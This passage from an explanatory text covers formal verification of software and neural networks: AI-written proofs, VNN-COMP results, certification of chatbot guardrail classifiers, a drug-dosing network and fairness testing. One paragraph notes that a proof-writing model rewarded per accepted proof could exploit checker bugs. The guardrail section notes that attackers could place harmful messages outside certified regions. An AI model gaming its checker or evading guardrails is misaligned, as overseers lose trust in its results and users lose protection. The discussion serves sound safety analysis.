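
Merigoux later worked on housing benefits, whose rules are much longer. *Rules, Computation and Politics* (2023), which he wrote with Marie Alauzen and Lilya Slimani, examines the choices programmers make, often unnoticed, when they turn these rules into code. If a statute does not settle such a choice, it is not a complete specification, and a verifier could at most prove that the program matches somebody's interpretation of it. Catala makes that interpretation easier to see and dispute, but showing that extra earnings never reduce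 a family's income would still require a separate proof.

### Proofs written by AI

The main objection to proof has long been the amount of work it takes, and language models may soon reduce that work. Nobody has to take a model's proof on trust, because a separate program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The model can therefore make as many attempts as its owner is willing to pay for.

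In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write programs that provably meet them. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the Rust language) and 27% in Lean (a proof assistant). The gap is probably due partly to Dafny's solver, which fills in most of the proof steps, while a proof in Lean has to spell out more of them. On the narrower task of verifying Dafny programs that people had already written, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

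Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so these figures probably understate what they can do now. But most of the problems are small, and the benchmark's success rates don't show what it would cost to verify another system like seL4, or to repair its proof after a change that breaks the invariants.

It also starts from finished specifications, which most software lacks. Keles, who is enthusiastic about these tools but doubts the larger promises, argues that translating ordinary language into a formal specification is now a crucial point of failure. No program can check that the formal version means what the person meant. *VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this step as well as on proofs. In Lean, the best model wrote a correct and complete specification for only about half of the tasks, and fewer than 5% of its proofs succeeded at the first attempt. So in 2025 the proof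 was still the harder part in Lean, while in Dafny the specification was already becoming the bottleneck.

AI-written proofs also require more reliable checkers. Developers have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof assistant used to verify CompCert. Monniaux and Boulmé consider it very unlikely that CompCert's developers exploited such a bug by accident, and assume that they would not do so on purpose. That assumption is less safe for a model trained with a reward for each proof the checker accepts, because a proof that exploits a bug would earn the same reward as a valid one.

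A mistake in the specification can be very small, as the benefits rule shows. A model asked to formalise "earning more should always pay" might write that total income never falls as earnings rise, or that it always increases. Withdrawing the supplement at 40p in the pound satisfies the first version but violates the second. If the legislature meant the second, a checker would still accept a correct proof of the first and give no sign of the mistake.

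## Proofs about trained neural networks

If the bank replaces its written lending rules with a neural network trained on past loans, nobody can point to a rule in the network and supply an invariant, as they could for a benefits calculator. A verifier has to work from the weights instead.

The theorems use the familiar precondition and postcondition. For every input in a stated region, the output stays within stated limits. For the bank, the region might be all applicants who earn over £50,000 and have no debts, and the limit might be a score of at least 0.7. For an image classifier, the region is usually one photograph and every image that differs from it by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the classifier must give them all the same label. Researchers call this second property local robustness.

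### Bounding the output of a small network

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. This is true because y is the distance between the two inputs, which can't be more than 1, but the verifier has to prove it from the formulas.

Bound propagation carries a range of possible values through the network, one layer at a time. The simplest version is interval arithmetic. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. Because 2 is more than 1.5, the verifier has to return "unknown".

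Interval arithmetic calculates the ranges of h₁ and h₂ separately, even though both depend on the same inputs. It therefore allows for both being 1 at once, which can't happen, so it has not found a violation. The method is sound, because the true output always lies inside the range it calculates, but it is incomplete, because that range can be too wide to show whether the property holds.

One remedy is to split the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is zero and h₁ equals x₁ − x₂, so y is at most 1. If x₁ is less than x₂, the same argument works with the roles reversed. The two cases cover every input, so the specification holds.

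Another remedy is to calculate tighter bounds. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. So h₁ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, the inputs cancel, which shows that y is at most 1 without any splitting. Most leading verifiers use straight-line bounds like these.

Straight-line bounds can also be too loose. If the network has a third unit, h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), and its output is h₁ − 2h₃, the true maximum is 0.5. The best straight-line bounds give 0.75, so they cannot prove a limit of 0.6. Splitting on whether x₁ is at least x₂ works here too. When x₁ is less than x₂, the output is zero. Otherwise, h₁ is exactly x₁ − x₂ and h₃ is at least (x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)/2, so the output is at most 0.5.

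Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure:

1. Calculate bounds for the region. If they satisfy the specification, the region is finished.
2. If not, search the region for a counterexample and run the network on any candidate.
3. If the search finds none, split the region in two and repeat the procedure on each part.

Verification by splitting into cases can be made complete for ReLU networks. Once the splits have fixed every unit as on or off, the network is linear and the verifier can find the exact maximum of its output.

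Each round of splitting can double the number of regions, so 20 rounds can produce about a million. This exponential growth is behind the NP-completeness result, though the verifier can often avoid most of it. For example, if x₁ lies between 0.6 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.5, then x₁ is always larger, so both units are already settled and no split is needed. More units are settled in small regions than in large ones, which is one reason so many published proofs are about small regions.

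A verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving the range of each input in the first example gives four boxes, and interval arithmetic then proves the specification in all of them. With five inputs, there would be 32 boxes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once would give about 10^925 boxes.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

The best-known early proofs concern the aircraft networks mentioned earlier, which belong to ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers had calculated the right advice for a large number of situations in advance, but the resulting table took up about two gigabytes, so they trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. Together, the networks take up less than three megabytes. Each one receives five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five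 possible pieces of advice, such as "turn left". The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with Reluplex in 2017. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. This property covers a large set of real situations, since all five inputs have a physical meaning.

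Reluplex extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming. It gives each ReLU unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and begins without enforcing the link between them. It finds values that satisfy the linear conditions and the negation of the property, then looks for units whose output isn't max(0, input) and repairs them one at a time. It splits the search into two cases, one with a unit on and one with it off, only after repairing that unit repeatedly. As with the benefits rule, the search ends either with a counterexample or with a contradiction in every branch, which proves the property.

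Reluplex proved some of the properties and found counterexamples to others. Checks took from a few seconds to several days, and some never finished. Researchers still use the same networks as a benchmark, with a limit of 116 seconds per check.

### What current tools can settle

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also translates the network into constraints and uses a solver to search for a counterexample. The most successful tool of recent years, α,β-CROWN, relies on straight-line bounds, which a graphics processor can calculate for thousands of regions at once. The line that bounds a ReLU unit from below can have any slope between 0 and 1, and the α stands for slopes that the tool adjusts to get the tightest result. The β stands for multipliers that add the conditions from earlier splits to the calculation.

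An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares such tools on the same questions and equally priced hardware. The 2025 contest had eight teams and 16 main sets of questions (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 24 main sets, with 3,373 questions in all (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Some of the 2026 results appear below.

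| Tool | "Property holds" | Counterexample found | Wrong answer or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled about 94% of the questions, with time limits that averaged just over two minutes per question. Vibecheck came a close second, although its two developers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

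SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs the projected gradient descent attack described earlier and then calculates straight-line bounds without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but gave only 27% as many proofs. Weaker hardware and networks that SuperSimple could not handle explain part of the gap. Still, it seems that an ordinary test usually finds a counterexample when one exists, and that the methods that need more computation are mostly useful for proving that none exists.

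SobolBox samples the inputs evenly, searches from the most promising points for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that the property holds if it has found no violation. It does not attempt a proof, and its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. In a competition for verifiers, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so a tool that was more than 94% sure from testing alone could expect to gain by answering.

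The 94% depends on which questions were included, so it can't be read as a success rate for neural networks in general. Nearly a third of the questions came from a single set about tiny text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) each. Some of the people who proposed questions also removed images that a simple method could already verify, while others kept easy ones.

Researchers at RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with a method that makes networks easier to verify, then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 runs, or 5%. Those runs alone took nearly 35 days of computing.

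The worst of the six was a widened version of another network in the group. Both had to keep the right label when each pixel changed by up to 2 on the 0 to 255 scale:

| | Narrower network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered images | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| Proved robust | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Timed out | 6.6% | 14.3% |

The wider network looks less robust, but the verifier also failed to reach a result on it more than twice as often, and whether a proof succeeds depends on the verifier as well as the network. If all the undecided images were safe, the wider network would be more robust, at 74.6% against 72.6%.

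Training a network so that its stability can be proved also lowers its accuracy. When the permitted change rises to 8 brightness levels, these classifiers label only about 57% of unaltered images correctly, whereas conventional training readily exceeds 90% on the same kind of image. A developer may reasonably prefer the more accurate network, even without a proof that it is stable.

### Is there a largest network that anyone can verify?

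A practical limit on verification of about ten million parameters would be consistent with most of the networks in the competition, but parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty. The aircraft networks have only 13,000 parameters each, yet checking some of their properties once took days. Networks in another set have up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and most of their weights are zero.

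The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters. The winner scored 2,344 out of 2,400 points on the main sets. Each set was worth 100 points, so the winner almost certainly settled at least one question about VGG16. That answer may have been a counterexample rather than a proof, though, and some of the questions allow only a single pixel to change. The score suggests that ten million parameters is not a hard limit for verification, but it doesn't show that every property of a network with 138 million can be verified.

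How hard a property is to prove depends on how many inputs can vary and by how much, how many units the bounds leave unsettled, and how the network was trained. It also depends on how the network is written. The tool Relusplitter, for example, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more unsettled units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### Getting closer to language models

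The large language models in use today have hundreds of billions of parameters. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues complain that verified models are not real models, since most research deals with small, simple networks.

The competition includes transformers, the type of network behind language models, but they classify small images. They have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, while a large language model has more than a million times as many. Their designers also replaced a standard component with one that is easier to verify. The networks label about 60% of images correctly. The property to be proved allows each pixel to change by one brightness level.

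Text poses a further problem because there is no simple way to define all the sentences that mean nearly the same thing, whereas changing every pixel slightly leaves a photograph looking the same. In the competition's text classifiers, an unverified language model does most of the processing by converting each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network then classifies. The proposers rewrite a sentence in many ways, draw a box around the resulting lists, and ask whether the small network gives every point in the box the same label. A proof covers any sentence whose list falls inside the box, but the list for a new paraphrase could fall outside it.

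Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, use a similar idea on guardrail classifiers, which are models that read the messages going into or out of a chatbot and block harmful ones. They trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In each, the language model turns an exchange into a long list of numbers x, and a final step called the head calculates a harm score:

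score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The w's and b are fixed weights, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The classifier blocks the exchange if the score exceeds a threshold.

Kezins and colleagues verify only the head. They run 10,000 hateful exchanges through the model, collect the lists of numbers, and draw a box around them. This box is their definition of harm. Because σ always rises with its input, the lowest score in the box is at the corner with the low end of each coordinate that has a positive weight and the high end of each coordinate that has a negative weight. If the score there is above the threshold, so is the score at every other point in the box. The check is exact and takes one calculation.

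None of the three classifiers passed. Kezins and colleagues also tried replacing the one large box with several smaller ones and using a more cautious threshold, but each time the head scored some point in a box too low. They conclude that all three classifiers have safety holes and that red-teaming cannot substitute for verification.

But the failing corner may not correspond to any text. Suppose each exchange is represented by two numbers with weights 2 and −1, b is 0, and the threshold is 0.5. Two harmful exchanges at (1, 0) and (2, 3) score 0.88 and 0.73, so the classifier blocks both. The box around them also contains the corner (1, 3), which scores 0.27, so the box fails verification even though the classifier blocks both exchanges. Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes to fit the data more closely, but the boxes still have empty corners. They also can't turn a failing point back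 into text, so the verifier never produces a message that a developer could read or use for retraining.

To show that the holes are real, they looked at the scores of the 10,000 exchanges themselves. Some were far below the threshold. The lowest score from the Llama classifier was 0.003, against a threshold of 0.80. This is good evidence that the classifiers fail, but it is the result of an ordinary test. All 10,000 exchanges lie inside the single large box by construction, so once one of them scores too low, the box is certain to fail and the proof adds nothing. (With the smaller boxes this is less clear, because the clustering method can leave some exchanges out of every box.)

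The boxes also define harm poorly. The GPT-2 box was tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless exchanges that had not been used to draw it. It contained 83 of the harmful ones, but only 56% of the exchanges inside it were harmful, so it also contained about 65 harmless ones. A GPT-2 classifier that passed the verification would have to block those too.

The Llama box contained only 23% of the new harmful exchanges. Kezins and colleagues think this is because the larger model spreads harmful content over a wide area, but the length of Llama's lists may explain much of it. Each list has 4,096 numbers, and a new exchange falls outside the box if even one of its numbers is beyond the range of the 9,900 exchanges used to draw the box. If the numbers varied independently, this alone would exclude more than half of the new harmful exchanges.

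The second method fits bell curves to the harmful exchanges and calculates what share of the curves lies above the threshold. This share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. The classifiers caught 85%, 100% and 86%, respectively, of the 100 harmful test exchanges. The certificate describes the curves, which seem to fit the BERT data badly. Counting how many of the 10,000 exchanges score above the threshold would measure the share of harmful exchanges caught more directly.

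Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they verify only the head and that their certificates don't cover harms missing from their examples. In the Llama classifier, the head is about one two-millionth of the model. The rest determines where each message lands, and a clever attacker would try to make a harmful message land outside the box.

### A drug-dosing network

Proofs can establish much more about a small network that has a few meaningful inputs. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verifies a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. The network's inputs are the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and it sets a dose every 12 hours. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units.

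They want to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives. A network verifier can't do this directly, because it considers one decision at a time and the drug's rise and fall in the blood follows a curve. They therefore divide the work. Let c be the concentration when the network chooses a dose, and let k be the highest rise in concentration that one unit of the drug can cause. Marabou proves that for every patient in the permitted ranges

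c + k × dose ≤ safe limit

This condition is linear, so Marabou can handle it. The proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, then checks an argument about how the concentration changes over time. By the next dose, the effect of every earlier dose has peaked and is falling. The concentration from then on is therefore at most its value at that moment plus the rise from the new dose, and the network keeps this sum within the limit. Staying within the limit is a loop invariant, so the proof covers any number of doses.

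This is an advance on checking single decisions, but it has several limits. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats anyone. The theorem sets no minimum dose, so a network that gave almost no drug would also satisfy it, and its patients might die of the infection. The model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume and assumes that the patient swallows the drug, but hospitals give vancomycin by drip for serious infections because the gut absorbs very little of it.

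The theorem also seems to contain a mistake. Its formulas allow a patient to start treatment with some of the drug already in the blood, and they use that amount to choose the first dose but omit it from the total concentration. The mistake is probably easy to fix, since the condition that Marabou proves already allows for the earlier drug. Machine-checking doesn't catch this kind of error, because the proof of the theorem as written is still valid.

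Two further problems come from joining the tools. Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate any proof that relies on that result. Marabou also can't handle strict inequalities, which are needed to prove that a value is at most some limit, because a verifier does this by searching for cases where the value is more than the limit. The team avoided this by changing the specification so that when the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the network must give a dose below some tiny amount, which they count as zero.

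They add that larger networks are possible because Marabou can handle "up to 68 million nodes", citing the 2024 competition. They seem to have misread the figure. In the 2026 report, 68 million is the number of parameters in the largest of a set of image-generating networks, and a network's presence in the competition doesn't show that Marabou verified it.

### From the proof to the network in use

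Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 comes to 100,000,000, because the format can't store that many digits precisely. Subtracting 100,000,000 from that result gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and different processors add them in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

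In earlier years the competition's organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another got credit for refuting it. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers ran it through one fixed version of the software. If the output then missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but its answer did not count against tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that this makes the results reproducible but does not settle which borderline answers are right. Some verifiers, including PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor, allow for rounding in their bounds. Another precaution is to prove a slightly stricter limit than needed, such as 1.49 instead of 1.5.

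The network also passes through a compiler before it runs. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) point out in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* that verification is particularly difficult when the compiled network differs from its source definition. A proof about the source then provides little assurance about what the machine executes, and CompCert's guarantee doesn't help because it covers programs written in C.

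Verifiers themselves have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool did so 955 times, which its developer blames partly on a last-minute bug. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer, so some false proofs may have gone undetected.

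Two sets of questions help check whether verification tools give correct answers. In one, the proposers planted counterexamples that the usual attacks are unlikely to find. The other turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks, by much the same method as the proof of NP-completeness. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

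Sometimes the verified network is not the one people use. Some databases find records with a tree of small networks, in which the first network chooses the second. Verifiers couldn't handle that choice, so the proposers trained a single larger network to do the same job. For an object detector, the proposers replaced the main part with a much smaller one. These substitutions make sense for comparing verifiers, but a proof about the substitute doesn't apply to the original.

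The biggest gap is between the range of inputs a theorem covers and the situations people care about. For example, one set of verification questions is about whether a robot that recognises objects indoors will give an object the same label when its camera moves, sometimes by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot driving across a room leaves such a range almost immediately.

*Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody can write them as a formula. Some researchers try to get closer to verifying such properties by placing an image-generating network in front of the network being verified. The verifier then checks every image that the generator can produce within a range of settings, such as the distance to a car. This defines the checked inputs in meaningful terms, but only testing can show whether the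 generated images resemble what a camera would see.

The bank has an easier task, because income and debt are already meaningful numbers, and the region can include every possible applicant. The bank might want to prove that raising only an applicant's income never lowers their score. This requires comparing two runs of the same network, and the competition's standard format could not express such comparisons directly until a new version came out in 2026.

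## Discrimination as a test case for both methods

The bank can ask about sex what it asked about income: if nothing else in an application changes, does the decision change? Race, sex and age are protected attributes, meaning characteristics on which the law restricts decisions. People who call lending software discriminatory may have either of two properties in mind:

- The swap property: changing only a protected attribute never changes the decision.
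- The ratio property: every group's approval rate is at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

US employment regulators have used the four-fifths figure since 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting hiring practices that may be unlawful. (Other measures of fairness exist, and some of them conflict.)

A single pair of applications can refute the swap property, even if no real applicant ever matches either one. The ratio property depends on who applies, because the same software can have very different approval rates in two populations.

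### Testing the swap property

Themis, a tool that Galhotra and colleagues built, generates a random application from a description of the valid inputs. It then tries the other values of the protected attribute and records whether any of them changes the decision. It repeats this until it has estimated the share of applications whose decision changes, to within a margin of error the tester chose.

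Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 decision programs trained on two public datasets, one with about 45,000 US census records and one with 1,000 German credit records. Twelve of the programs came from research on avoiding discrimination. One of these, a decision tree trained not to discriminate by gender, gave favourable results to men and women at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart. Yet changing the applicant's gender flipped the result for 11% of applications, and changing the applicant's race flipped it for 38%. Equal rates do not show that the software ignores gender, because flips that favour women can cancel flips that favour men.

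The method is weak when it finds no flips in a program, because its formula for the margin of error then gives zero and Themis stops as soon as it has run its minimum number of tests. Galhotra and colleagues say that Themis can "verify" that such programs do not discriminate, but the 3/n bound is a better guide. By that bound, a program with no flips in a thousand tests could still produce flips in up to three applications per thousand.

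Random draws also find few violations when violations are rare. According to *Fairness Testing: A Comprehensive Survey and Analysis of Trends* (2022), Aequitas, a tool by Udeshi and colleagues, was the first to search in two phases. It draws applications at random until it finds some whose decisions flip, then makes small changes to their other attributes to look for more nearby. This relies on the clustering of failures described earlier. (An unrelated toolkit for auditing bias, presented in *Aequitas* (2018), has the same name.)

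### Search and proof on the same networks

To prove the swap property for a neural network, a verifier can make two copies of the network that share every input except the protected attribute, then use a solver to search for an input on which the copies disagree. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) tried this on 25 small networks of 10 to 318 units each, and the solver settled the question for only one of them within 30 hours.

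The verifier Fairify makes the problem easier by dividing the inputs into as many as 16,000 regions. Within each region, it deletes the units that are always off, which often removes most of the network, and gives the solver 100 seconds. If the solver fails, Fairify also deletes units that are almost always off. A proof obtained that way applies only to the reduced network, so the developer would have to use that network instead of the original.

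With a limit of half an hour per network, Fairify reached an answer for 19 of the 25. It found a violation in all 19, although Biswas and Rajan call these networks verified. It did not prove the swap property for any whole network, which would have required covering every region. On one census network with 145 units, Fairify took an average of 132 seconds per region, so 16,000 regions would take about 24 days. It reached no answer for half of the regions it tried.

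Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, ran a guided search on the same 25 networks. The search starts with an existing record and the pattern of units that are on and off for it, then uses a solver to look for another value of the protected attribute that would change this pattern. If the new value also flips the decision, the search has found a violation. They also measured how often random swaps on existing records flipped the decision. Their results are below, with Fairify's for comparison.

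| Method | Networks with a violation found | Networks missed where another method found one |
|---|---|---|
| Random swaps | 19 | 5 |
| Guided search from up to 1,500 records | 23 | 1 |
| Fairify, 30 minutes each | 19 | 5 |

The random swaps and Fairify missed different networks, and together they found violations in 24 of the 25. The guided search added no others. The time limits were unequal, since some guided searches ran for many hours. When Fairify was given an hour instead of 30 minutes, it found violations in three of the five networks it had missed.

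The hardest violation to find was the one that the guided search missed, in a German credit network with only 24 units. Random swaps produced no flips, and the guided search ran for more than 14 hours without finding it. Fairify split the inputs into 201 regions, proved 199 of them free of violations and found violations in the other two, all in about three minutes. The guided search changed only the protected attribute of records it already had, so it could not reach a violation that required an unusual combination of other attributes.

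Such a violation may affect nobody, because no real applicants may match the ones in it. For example, one pair that Fairify reported for another network were both 89 years old and worked 59 hours a week. A network also violates the swap property whether one decision flips or a million do. Huang and colleagues found that random swaps flipped 9.3% of one network's decisions, but only between 1.0% and 2.6% in three retrained versions. All four networks violate the property, so a yes-or-no proof would not show the clear improvement that random testing measures.

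Huang and colleagues tested whether their tool could also prove the property by setting the weights on age to zero in the five German credit networks. Age then can't affect the decision, which is clear from inspecting the weights. The tool proved this for the two smallest networks, with 23 and 24 units, though one proof finished only two seconds before the 30-minute limit. It ran out of time on the other three.

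Finding a fairness violation doesn't remove it, so some researchers try to build a guarantee of fairness into the network. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) does this during training, and *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) aims to repair networks that are already trained.

### Proving the ratio property

A proof about approval rates needs a population model, a mathematical description of how often each kind of applicant occurs. FairSquare, which Aws Albarghouthi and colleagues published in 2017, takes this model as a short program that generates random applicants. It fills the set of approved applicants with boxes whose probabilities it can calculate, and their total is a lower limit on the approval rate. Doing the same for refused applicants gives an upper limit. FairSquare adds boxes until these limits show whether the ratio of the two groups' approval rates is above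 or below the required figure. The result is a proof if the population model is right, but the method only suited small models.

VeriFair, which Osbert Bastani and colleagues published in 2019, draws random applicants from the population model and counts approvals. It works by random testing and has a stated chance of being wrong, though they call it a verifier. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating an approval rate to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 applicants at 95% confidence. Reducing the chance of error from one in 20 to one in ten billion raises this only to about 119,000. VeriFair could therefore handle a network more than 100,000 times larger than any that earlier fairness verifiers had managed.

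Approval rates suit testing because, unlike the very rare failures discussed earlier, they are seldom close to zero.

### Bias certificates for language models

A language model has no input labelled "sex", but a tester can write prompts that differ only in the person's sex and compare the answers. LLMCert-B, which Isha Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024, draws sets of such prompts at random, often with random or hostile text added in front. It counts the sets that produce biased answers and calculates limits on how often this happens. If 50 sets produced no biased answers, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of about 6% for the rate.

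*Lumos* (2025) extends this to other behaviour. The tester writes a short program that generates random prompts. The example specifications include one for bias between groups and one for questions about which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for people with another. Certificates like these apply only to the chosen prompts and depend on how the answers are judged.

*COFT* (2026) takes a different approach and changes how the model picks each token, the word or part of a word that it produces next. The method compares the model's probabilities with those for a counterfactual version of the prompt. It allows only tokens to which both give a probability of at least τ. The remaining difference between the two sets of probabilities is then at most

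(1/τ) × √(D/2)

where D is a standard measure, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, of how far apart the probabilities were before this restriction. If τ is 0.05 and D is 0.02, the formula gives 2, which is useless because the difference can never exceed 1. For this τ, D has to be below 0.005 before the formula promises anything.

Even a strong guarantee for each token can be weak for a whole answer. If the probabilities differ by at most 1% at each step, the guarantee still allows two answers of 500 tokens to differ about 99% of the time. They might differ much less often in practice, and many of the differences could be harmless, but the theorem doesn't establish either.

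### When the software ignores the group

The bank can most easily guarantee the swap property by withholding the protected attribute from its software. The proof is then one line long, however large the network is, because an attribute the software never receives can't affect the decision.

Suppose that this software approves 70% of applicants from a northern district and 30% from a southern one. Of the applicants in group A, 80% live in the north and 20% in the south. In group B, the shares are reversed. The approval rates are

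Group A: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

Group B: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%

The ratio is 0.61, far below four-fifths, although nobody's decision would change if only their group did.

A careless tester would miss this too. Unless the tester supplies realistic applications, Themis chooses each attribute independently, so half of each group's simulated applicants would come from each district, and both groups would have an approval rate of 50%. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the gap between groups cannot exceed the share of applications with flipped decisions. But their theorem gives every possible application equal weight, and in practice some applications are more common than others. With 1,000 real applications from each group, the bank could estimate each approval rate to within about three percentage points, so it would be very unlikely to miss a gap of 24 points.

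Conversely, the bank could violate the swap property while approving both groups at the same rate, for example by approving a random 30% of one group and the richest 30% of the other.

### Kim's reply

Kroll and colleagues wanted designers to build guarantees into software from the start and doubted how much audits could establish. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), the law professor Pauline Kim replied that the causes of bias often lie outside the code, so technical guarantees can't replace audits of how a system's decisions affect different groups.

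Most of her examples concern hiring. An employer may train software to predict physical strength when the job mainly requires manual dexterity. The supervisors whose ratings serve as training data may be prejudiced. Women may also do less well in a job because they get no mentoring or suffer harassment, in which case even accurate performance figures reflect unfair treatment.

Kim uses these examples against two remedies that Kroll and colleagues discuss. One is to hire some candidates at random and learn from how well they perform. Kim answers that if prejudiced supervisors judge their performance, the new data will repeat the old bias. The other remedy is to require similar outcomes for similar people. That fails if an employer measures qualities such as leadership in a biased way, because equally good leaders will not appear similar in the data.

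Newer tools can examine some of these causes. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) describes a method that changes a few training labels to see how biased labels may have affected a particular prediction. This could help detect the effects of prejudiced ratings, but it would not reveal that the employer is measuring the wrong quality.

Some outcomes are precise enough to enforce, whatever caused them, although Kim is right that no proof about the code can rule out every discriminatory outcome. If the bank changed its approval rates to 59% in the north and 41% in the south, the ratio would rise to just over four-fifths. The bank could prove this from the figures on where each group lives, but the proof would hold only while those figures remained accurate. It also would not show whether the original gap was unjust or whether the new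 loans were wise.

Kroll and colleagues had also suggested that the law might prevent companies from acting on an audit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because nearly all the promotions would have gone to white candidates. Kim reads the case narrowly, because the city had taken results away from identifiable people who had studied for the exam under announced rules. In her view, an employer that changes its software for future applicants does not do this. She cites a later case in which a court allowed the city of Buffalo to introduce a new police promotion exam, even if it had done so partly to get more racially balanced results. Her discussion is about employment law, and she says only that the principles probably extend to other areas such as credit.

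Much of the case for proof still holds after her reply. An audit of outcomes can miss violations of the swap property that are rare or that cancel out because they run in opposite directions. A proof can rule out both kinds before the bank decides any applications. It can also help explain why two groups fare differently, which Kim concedes audits don't establish. An auditor who finds the gap between groups A and B, and knows from a proof that the software never uses the applicant's group, can go straight to examining other attributes, such as the district.

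### Too many subgroups to check

An auditor also has to decide which groups to compare. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population divided equally by race and sex, in which the software approves every black man and white woman and refuses every black woman and white man. Men, women, black people and white people all have an approval rate of 50%, so an auditor who compared people only by race or only by sex would find no disparity.

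Here the auditor could check all four combinations. But with 20 yes-or-no attributes, each of which a subgroup may require, exclude or ignore, there are about 3.5 billion subgroups, and with 40 attributes there are about 10^19. The difficulty comes from the number of groups to compare rather than the number of possible applications. Kearns and colleagues point out that the difficulty is in the computing, since the data needed grow only in proportion to the number of attributes.

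They prove that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is equivalent to a known problem called weak agnostic learning. Given a family of simple rules, the task is to find one that predicts labels noticeably better than guessing, if such a rule exists, even though no rule may fit perfectly. To see the connection, treat the software's decisions as the labels and suppose that it approves half of all applicants. Let a subgroup make up a share α of applicants and have an approval rate of ½ + β. Predicting approval for its members and refusal for everyone else is then correct with probability

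½ + 2αβ

If the subgroup has a low approval rate, the auditor reverses the predictions. In the example, black women are a quarter of the population and their approval rate is 50 points below the average. Predicting refusal for them and approval for everyone else is therefore right 75% of the time. So finding a large subgroup with an unusual approval rate is equivalent to finding a good prediction rule.

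Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even for rules as simple as "black and female", so no fast method is likely to find an unfairly treated subgroup whenever one exists. As with network verification, particular cases may still be easy, and people use learning methods successfully every day.

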